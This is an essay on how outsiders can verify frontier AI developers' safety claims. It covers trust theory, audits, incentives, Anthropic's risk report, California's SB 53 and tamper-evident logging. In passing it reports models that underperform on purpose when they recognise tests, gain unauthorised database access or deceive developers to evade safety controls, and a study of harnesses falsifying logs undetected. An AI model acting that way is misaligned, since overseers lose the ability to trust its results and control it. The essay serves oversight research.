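# Verification and Trust in AI Safety Assurance: What Audits Can and Cannot Guarantee

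## Trust, verification and assurance: the basic notions

AI safety assurance means giving outsiders good reason to believe or disbelieve what a developer, the company that trains an AI model, says about the model's safety. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models up to a year behind the state of the art as frontier. An outsider can take the developer's word for a claim or check it against evidence that the developer could not easily have faked.

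A developer's staff know what went into a model, which tests they ran and which results they left out of the published account. Users, insurers, investors and governments mostly do not, although they bear much of the risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some of this secrecy has a good reason. For instance, developers hold back their analyses of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon because the analyses could themselves help someone build one.

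People can make false safety claims without lying. Safety teams can misjudge a system they do not fully understand, and managers trying to meet a launch date can press them to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders therefore have to worry about both error and deception, and evidence that rules out error may do little to rule out deception.

### Trust and its risks

Trust means relying on someone's word or conduct without being able to check it. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, something A cares about. For example, a patient trusts a surgeon with her health. The surgeon needs some freedom to decide what this requires, since the patient cannot specify every cut in advance. But the same freedom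 lets a careless or malicious surgeon pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly. The patient then goes on trusting the surgeon, who can harm her again. For Baier, the special risk of trust is harm that the truster has not yet noticed.

A developer's testing team has the same kind of freedom. It chooses the tasks, how long the model may try, and what counts as success. Someone who reads only that the model "passed" cannot tell whether the team made those choices because they were sensible or because they were convenient.

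Baier also separated trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one morning he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Shoppers can count on a grocer's love of profit to keep poison off the shelves and still not trust him. In her view, reliance becomes trust when one depends on the other person's good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports later objections that good will is unnecessary, because people trust strangers without assuming any, and insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim.

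The wider definition of trust, relying on something without being able to check it, leaves out motive. An investor who believes a developer's test report because a false one would invite a lawsuit still meets this definition, since she cannot check the report herself. But her reason is reasonable only if someone could discover that the report was false, so even trust in a developer's self-interest depends on someone being able to check.

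The word "accepted" in Baier's formula also matters. Replying later to a critic in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) took acceptance to include something close to welcoming one's situation, as opposed to feeling anxious or resentful about it. By that standard, much of the public does not trust AI developers. Criminals might use a model to attack a hospital, for example, and its patients are exposed to that risk without having agreed to it.

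### Placing trust well

Trustworthiness means being honest, competent and reliable, whether or not anyone trusts you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can exist without the other. A careful firm can fail to convince a suspicious public, and a fraudulent firm can keep the trust of investors who had good evidence that it was trustworthy. In the encyclopedia's terms, those investors' trust was justified because it followed the evidence, but it was not well-grounded because the firm was untrustworthy.

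This distinction decides what a programme of "building trust in AI" should aim at. The philosopher Onora O'Neill addressed the general question in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. British opinion polls seemed to show a collapse of trust in public institutions, and the usual proposal was more accountability and openness. In the excerpts published as O'Neill (2002), *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she doubted that trust had collapsed, because people who told pollsters that they distrusted doctors still wanted their operations. (She added that where people cannot opt out, their conduct is poor evidence of trust or mistrust.) She also rejected the goal of simply increasing trust, since people who send their savings to a pyramid scheme have plenty of it. The aim is to trust only those who are trustworthy, and "well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance".

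O'Neill used "active inquiry" to mean tracing a particular claim to a particular source and running some checks on that source. Reading a second newspaper that copied the first does not count, and neither does receiving more information without a way to sort the true from the false. She thought that openness could make matters worse, since people who know that their every word will become public may distort the truth. A developer could publish several hundred pages of test results and leave readers as dependent on its honesty as before.

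O'Neill held that deception rather than secrecy undermines trust. Patients confide in doctors, and the confidentiality does not harm the relationship. If she is right, a developer can keep its secrets and still deserve trust, provided that somebody competent can examine them. She asked for "substantive and knowledgeable independent judgement" by people with the time and experience to assess the evidence, and warned against indicators that officials pick because they are easy to measure. Hospitals that had to shorten their waiting lists had reason to favour whichever procedures shortened them fastest, and a developer could abuse a pass mark on a safety test in the same way.

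### Verification, assurance and audit

Verification means showing that a claim is true, using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's honesty. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, and it comes in degrees. In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines the developer's claims, systems or practices.

A household example shows how the terms differ. A landlord tells a new tenant that an engineer serviced the boiler in March. If she turns on the heating without checking, she trusts him. Whether he is trustworthy is a separate fact about him. If she phones the engineer, who confirms the date, she has verified the claim, because she no longer relies on the landlord's honesty, though she now relies on the engineer's. Her assurance is the confidence that her evidence justifies. It is high for the claim that somebody serviced the boiler and lower for the claim that the boiler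 is safe. An audit would be an examination of the boiler and the paperwork by a city inspector with no ties to the landlord.

Official usage of "assurance" varies. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, so a feeling of safety alone does not qualify. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses the word for the activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is.

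Verification can take the place of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him, at least past some threshold. O'Neill went further and said that we do not need trust where we have guarantees or proofs. But checks also support trust, as she described. A tenant who has confirmed three of her landlord's statements has better reason to believe a fourth that she has not confirmed. In practice, almost all checking of AI developers both replaces some trust and supports the trust that is still needed, because nobody can check everything.

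An auditor may verify a claim by looking at confidential records, but the public sees only the auditor's conclusion and has to take it on trust. How much confidence a sceptical reader should have in that conclusion depends on what the auditor saw and how much of it came from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade this confidence, and only the highest is meant to rule out serious deception by the developer. They also point out that verifying a trivial claim is worth little. Even conclusive proof that a company "thought about safety" before a release would not make anyone safer.

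In April 2020, fifty-nine authors from companies, universities and research institutes took up the problem in roughly these terms in a joint report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). They observed that over eighty AI organisations had announced ethical principles, but that outsiders could seldom tell whether the organisations kept them. Airline passengers, they noted, rely on laws, technologies and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety. They urged AI developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough to be proved false and open to evidence and argument. They described ten mechanisms to support such claims, including institutional ones, such as outside auditing and sharing incident reports; software ones, such as audit trails (records that let others check later what happened); and hardware ones, such as secure chips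 and exact accounts of computing power. They conceded that not all important claims can be verified. They also used "trust" for the confidence one party gains from evidence about another's claims, which is closer to what "assurance" means above. OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, said that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. Almost six years later, he and a largely new group of co-authors wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing of frontier developers, in the full sense they gave the term, did not yet exist.

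### One claim in six parts

Suppose that a developer releases a model with this statement: "this model was tested for dangerous cyberattack ability before release, and it passed". The sentence is short and sounds like a single fact. It omits who ran the test, on which copy of the model, and what counted as a pass. For a reader to take from it the comfort it offers, six things have to be true:

1. The developer ran the test, and recorded it, as described.
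2. The model now in service is the one that took the test.
3. The developer left out no more dangerous system.
4. The test measures the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks.
5. Passing the test implies that the risk is acceptable.
6. Whoever confirms all this is competent and free to say otherwise.

Doubts add up across the list. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of each of the six parts, and treats them as independent, should be only about 53 per cent sure of the whole (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The parts are not really independent, because a dishonest developer would probably fail several together. Without any assumption about how the doubts overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. Either way, strong evidence for one part cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another.

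The parts also need different kinds of evidence. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about the use of AI in fields such as medicine and credit, distinguishes formal, empirical and institutional checks. Formal checks are decisive, but only inside a specified formal system. Empirical checks yield probabilities. Institutional checks are those that societies apply to decisions about people's rights and safety. The example claim needs all three.

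An outsider can check whether the test happened as described (part 1) by looking at the tasks, the prompts, the scoring rules and the logs of the model's output. These have to include the runs that went badly, and the outsider needs some reason to think that nobody rewrote the records afterwards.

Identity (part 2) needs a link between the file that the developer tested and the file now used to answer users. This link breaks easily because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Comparing a mathematical fingerprint of the model taken at the test with one taken in service could show that the two files match. The surrounding software, which may filter requests or give the model new tools, could still have changed.

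Part 3 is harder, because it is a claim that something does not exist. Every record that a developer hands over can be accurate while a stronger model runs on other machines, either for the company's own researchers or, with fewer safeguards, for selected customers. Such records are correct, because the declared facts are true, but incomplete, because the developer did not declare everything relevant. Evidence of completeness has to come from some total that the developer does not control item by item. An auditor might compare the computing power the company used with the amount its declared projects account for, or interview staff who would know of an undeclared project.

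The evidence for part 4 is scientific. A model's failure to break into a practice network under test conditions does not prove that it cannot. It may have refused because of its safety training, in which case a user who got around the refusals would have access to its full ability, so testers can ask for a version with few safeguards. They can also give the model better tools and more attempts, or compare its scores with what skilled attackers achieve in practice. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose. Konrad and colleagues class test suites as empirical checks, which are practical and cover a wide range but are incomplete.

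No measurement can settle part 5, because benchmarks are, as Konrad and colleagues put it, "evidence, not authorization". Acceptable risk depends on who could get hold of the model, what defences their targets have, how much harm a successful attack would do, and who has the standing to decide that the remaining risk is tolerable. Two honest experts could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether to release the model. Part 5 needs an argument that leads from the test result to a judgement about harm, with its assumptions open to challenge.

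The last part concerns the people who do the audit. O'Neill raises the general worry when writing that "Auditors scrutinise accounts (but are they trustworthy?)". An outsider would want to know the auditor's qualifications, who pays them, and whether their contract lets them publish an unwelcome finding. Such contracts are usually private, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

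O'Neill's question applies to the other parts as well. A log is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. Anyone who relies on a model's fingerprint assumes that the chips and programs that computed it worked correctly. Those chips and programs belong to the trusted base, which is everything one must take on trust for a given verification to mean anything. An accreditation body can vouch for the auditor, but then someone has to vouch for the accreditation body. O'Neill concluded that "at some point we just have to trust". Applied to AI developers, her conclusion suggests that verification narrows what outsiders must trust and moves that trust elsewhere, but does not remove it.

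The thesis could be wrong in two ways. First, some check might leave nothing to trust. A mathematical proof about a model looks like the best candidate, given O'Neill's remark about proofs. Second, the narrowing might be an illusion, because moving trust helps only if it ends up with someone who has less reason to deceive or whom others can check more easily. The tenant's engineer, for example, has less to gain than the landlord from lying about the boiler. Replacing trust in a developer with trust in an auditor whom the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss may gain very little.

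## Relying on the developer's word

The easiest way to handle a developer's safety claim is to believe it. People take most companies at their word most of the time, and they are often right to. Anyone who wants outsiders to check AI developers therefore has to explain why a developer's word is not enough.

### The case for trusting developers

Those who favor trusting developers can argue that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, that checking is slow and expensive, and that a developer caught lying would suffer for it. If all of this is true, an outsider who insists on checking spends a lot of time and money to learn what the developer would have told her honestly at the start.

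Developers mostly do know more about their models than outsiders do. They hold the test logs and the unreleased models, and they employ many of the people who can interpret them. The pool of outside experts is small, and developers hire from it. For example, after working on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, one writer joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI, though another writer went to the state agency that receives companies' incident reports.

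However, a developer can have all the data and still reason badly from it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, such as its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

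METR found these flaws by reading the report and some extra material from Anthropic. A developer's data advantage shrinks as soon as it shares the data with someone competent, so that advantage is a poor reason for outsiders not to ask for the data.

Checking is slow. Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. A developer that releases a new model every few months could hardly wait that long each time. The US government agency NTIA, in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), reported a further worry that new companies, unlike large ones, could not afford compulsory certification before release. The agency also thought it impractical to certify every AI system.

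These are good arguments against checking everything before release, but weaker ones against checking a few of the most capable models or a random sample of claims. A tax office audits only a small share of returns, yet the chance of an audit still deters many people from cheating. NTIA itself concluded that developers should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and to keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use.

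### When a promise is credible

The remaining argument is that developers have too much to lose by lying. Let *G* be what a developer gains from a false safety claim, *L* what it loses if someone exposes the claim, and *p* the chance of exposure. A developer that cares only about money does better to tell the truth when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose faking the test in the example claim lets a developer release its model a month early, which is worth $50 million, and exposure would cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Honesty then pays if the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. If the only penalty were a fine of $1 million, lying would pay even if exposure were certain. The inequality leaves out the many people at AI companies who care about safety for its own sake. But an outsider cannot easily tell how many there are, or whether they win the argument when a launch date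 is close.

The chance of exposure varies a lot with the kind of claim. If a developer exaggerates how well its model writes code, many programmers will soon notice. Hardly any customer would notice that the developer had skipped a test for cyberattack ability, and if criminals later used the model in an attack, investigators might never trace the attack back to the model. Reputation therefore protects the public much less against rare disasters than against faults that customers meet every day.

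Whistleblowers make it more likely that false claims are exposed when customers cannot judge them. An engineer might know that her company invented a test result (part 1 of the example claim) or kept quiet about a more dangerous system (part 3). But she has to recognise the problem as misconduct and be willing to risk her career over it. Whistleblowers also do little about mistakes that nobody inside the company has noticed, such as the miscounted survey answer. A developer can be held liable for carelessness as well as lying, but a court must first establish what happened and will often have to rely on the developer's own records.

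The threat of punishment can also make promises vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' plans for managing severe risks, acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to delete the details. The study also notes a risk that its grading could lead companies to write strong commitments mainly to look good. A promise deters misconduct only if outsiders could recognise a breach and the company cannot quietly rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

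Competition makes honesty more expensive. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a month's head start might be worth $200 million instead of $50 million. For honesty to pay, the same developer would then have to expect a 40 per cent chance of exposure. Fear that a rival will release first can also lead an honest team to test for two weeks instead of six, and to believe sincerely that two weeks were enough.

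A rival has a motive to expose a developer's false claims. In September 2026, Elon Musk called for the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Without such an arrangement, a rival can usually test only what is already on sale, which reveals little about systems that a developer keeps in-house. A rival that neglects the same safety measures also has a reason not to expose the developer.

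Developers could try to escape the race by promising each other to slow down. But even if each would rather have everyone test thoroughly than have everyone rush, each would do best by rushing while the others test. A developer that agrees to wait therefore needs to know that its rivals are waiting too, which gives developers their own reason to want verification. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for pacing frontier development that asked companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies kept their commitments. OpenAI backed a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

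Endorsing a proposal is easy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other measures, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

### How well developers have kept their promises

In 2023, several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric to score what each company had done to meet them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

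These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers had only public information, which they found left companies' actual conduct highly uncertain more than two years after the commitments. Apple may have done very little, or it may have done a good deal without disclosing it. The commitments were often too vague to show what would count as keeping them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. The researchers recommended that future commitments be publicly verifiable. The gap between 83 and 13 per cent at least shows that not every company demonstrated that it had kept its promise to the White House.

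The study of safety frameworks has a different weakness. The researchers took what companies had written at face value, so a company that made good promises but didn't keep them could score well. Their example was xAI, which had promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

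Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure more broadly, scoring developers on 100 indicators that cover topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The December 2025 edition covered thirteen companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven submitted reports about their main models, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

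Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team updated the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, but leaving those two out would raise the average only to about 45, so they explain little of the drop. The size of the real decline is uncertain, but nothing in the scores suggests that customers or investors are pushing developers towards openness.

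The index measures disclosure, and a developer could disclose a great deal about a dangerous model, so it is more useful for showing what information outsiders lack. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models after release. An auditor looking for undeclared systems (part 3 of the example claim) would need the computing power figures. Stanford University (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

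### Two versions of one risk report

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public statements with its internal documents. METR could do so in 2026 because Anthropic showed it a private version of the August risk report.

The comparison concerned an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is the point at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" AI progress. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this point when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from something else, such as more computing power. The threshold matters because AI that speeds up its own development could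 leave less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

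METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it. By then Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

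As far as outsiders can tell, the public sentence in August was honest. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower still. But a reader of the public version could not know that the estimate was so close to the line, or that Anthropic itself thought it might be on the wrong side. The word "passed" in the example claim could hide the same thing. A model passes whether it stays just under the danger line on an imprecise test or comes nowhere near it, but only the second result is very reassuring.

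Anthropic also chose the threshold, collected the measurements and decided whether it had crossed the threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list a revision to this threshold since the previous risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already called an earlier version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Openly changing a plan does not break a promise, but outsiders cannot rely on a threshold that the developer is free to change.

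The same report contains some of the best evidence for trusting Anthropic. The company disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had not run on a large set of conversations with contractors for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also gave METR the private version that made the criticism possible. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review, although it had the right to veto it.

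In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed that Anthropic had voluntarily revealed so much, some of it alarming, but his approval depended on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Candour about some failures is evidence of good character and should raise a reader's confidence somewhat, but it cannot show that the list is complete. The gap in the filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the August report disclosed it only after it had ended. METR's access did not solve the problem for everyone else, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

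### California's "trust but verify" law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, tries to combine trust with checking. Singer and colleagues explain it as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who write detailed safety rules now may lock in bad ones because the technology changes so fast, but if they wait until they understand the risks, the rules may come too late. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. It also gives public bodies powers to check what the companies claim.

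The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it lets them decide most of what the framework contains. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, whereas Illinois has since passed a law that requires audits.

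SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on such risks if they report serious dangers. Companies must report certain incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These provisions increase both the chance that a lie will be exposed and the penalty if it is. In the earlier example, though, a month's head start was worth $50 million, so a single maximum fine would hardly matter. Most of the deterrent would have to come from the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow.

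The law defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

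Many of the most informative events fall outside this definition. Singer and colleagues mention models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer whose model did this without injuring anyone might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but an authority that hears mostly about deaths and disasters has few near misses to learn from. Singer and colleagues urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

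They also want the state to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, and to prepare for AI that automates its own development. The August risk report exposed this last gap. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that the early transparency laws do not focus on it. A Californian official who read only the public version of Anthropic's report would have had little reason to ask how far below two the company's estimate was.

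## Audit trails: what a tamper-evident record shows

Part 1 of the example claim is that the developer ran and recorded the cyberattack test as described. An auditor usually arrives weeks or months after the test, when only the audit trail remains. Suppose the model broke into the practice network on one attempt out of two hundred, and somebody deleted the record of that attempt before the auditor came. In an ordinary log file, the deletion might leave no trace. A tamper-evident log can let the auditor detect the deletion, though it does not prevent it.

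### Hashes, chains and trees

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If a developer gives an auditor the hash of its test log in March and the log itself in June, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether the log has changed. The developer discloses almost nothing in March, because nobody can work back from the hash to a long log.

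A single hash is enough for a finished log that the auditor can read in full. For a log that keeps growing, the developer can link the entries in a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, computes each entry's hash from the entry itself, its number and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *n* ‖ *entry*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes entry 500, its hash and every hash after it change.

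However, whoever controls the log can change entry 500 and then recompute all the later hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that its chain alone cannot reveal such a rewrite. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. To make both kinds of tampering detectable, the company can give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside it, who will then notice if the chain later ends differently.

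Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 500 belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor has to recompute every hash from there to the end. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With four records, the developer hashes each record, then each pair of hashes, then the two results:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

*root* = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

Changing any record changes every hash above it, up to the single hash at the top, called the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with a similar tree. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the developer gives the auditor the record and two hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor hashes record 3 herself, combines the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and checks that the result matches the root the developer gave her earlier. She does not need to see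 the other three records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. Sending the hash of every record would take about 34 million bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, argues that a log's keeper should be able to prove to a suspicious auditor both that any given entry is still in the log and that the current log agrees with its earlier state. An inclusion proof shows the first, and a consistency proof shows the second. According to *Right to History* (2026), a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes in Crosby and Wallach's design.

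Say the log held four records on Monday, when the developer published its root, and holds eight on Friday. Friday's root is the hash of Monday's root joined to a hash that covers records 5 to 8. The developer supplies that second hash. The auditor joins it to Monday's root, which she already has, hashes the result and compares it with Friday's root. If anyone had changed one of Monday's four records, the two would not match. Other record counts can need more hashes, but the limit in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* works out at 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for the log of 1,048,576 records.

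The developer should also sign and date each root, so that it cannot disown the root later, and publish it where everyone sees the same one. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log keeper could show different versions of a log to different people. An auditor might get a log that includes the break-in while a regulator gets one that leaves it out, and all the proofs would be valid for both. They would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

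One way to give everyone the same root is to put it on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that does this for every hundred entries. It cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so a million entries would cost about $23, and price is not what keeps developers from publishing such roots.

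Crosby and Wallach promise protection only for entries made before the log keeper turns dishonest, and outsiders do not know when that happens. If a developer publishes the log's root hash every Friday, someone has three days to delete the record of a Tuesday break-in before any published root covers it. Publishing every few minutes shortens this period but does not eliminate it.

Tamper-evident logs can also stay confidential. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry under its own key, so a developer can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that can make old contents unreadable once a retention period ends, and an auditor can still verify the chain because the hashes remain. Trade secrecy and privacy law are therefore weak excuses for not keeping such a log. All of this assumes that nobody can break the hash function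 or forge the signatures. That assumption became less safe in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

### Certificate Transparency

Merkle trees already protect a very large public record of website certificates. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates that would let anyone holding them impersonate websites. The break-in prompted engineers to create Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

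Andrew Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, describes the process. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser looks for enough receipts from logs that it recognises, and refuses to load the page if they are missing. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two receipts for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, from logs run by at least two different operators. (Laurie and colleagues' specification was meant to replace the original one, but by Ayer's account it never caught on.)

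The system works at a very large scale. By late 2025, Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority, was often issuing ten million certificates a day, and Feisty Duck reports that many logs hold more than two billion. Even in a log with two billion entries, an inclusion proof needs only 31 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

The Merkle trees ensure that nobody can remove a certificate from a log without detection, but they don't make authorities submit certificates. Browsers do that by rejecting certificates without receipts, which makes those certificates useless for an ordinary website. In December 2025, Ayer found that sixteen authorities had mishandled a switch to new logs and issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected.

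Where browsers do not enforce the rule, finding a bad certificate takes luck. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without the company's permission. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's browsers did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did. Fina happened to log the certificates anyway, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, over eighteen months after the first was issued. The logs had recorded the certificates correctly, but Cloudflare, which runs both public logs and a service that monitors them, admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it had failed to watch properly for certificates covering its own addresses. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the twelve certificates.

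A regulator could borrow the browsers' rule and refuse to count any safety test that the developer had not registered in a public log before starting it. If the developer registered 200 attempts and reported on 199, anyone who checked the log could see that one was missing. But the rule would work less well than it does for certificates, because a secret test is still useful to a developer, while a certificate that browsers reject is useless to a criminal impersonating a bank. The developer could privately test ten versions of the model, find one that passes, and then register and run an official test on only that version.

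### Integrity, correctness and completeness

A log can be reliable in three separate ways. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written, it is correct if each entry was true at the time, and it is complete if it includes everything relevant. Hashes and Merkle trees protect only integrity.

An entry can be false without anyone intending to deceive. If the developer's testing software crashes during an attempt and records the crash as "model failed to break in", the false entry will still have a valid signature and a valid inclusion proof. Every later check will confirm that nobody has altered it.

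In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent, passes its commands to other programs and writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

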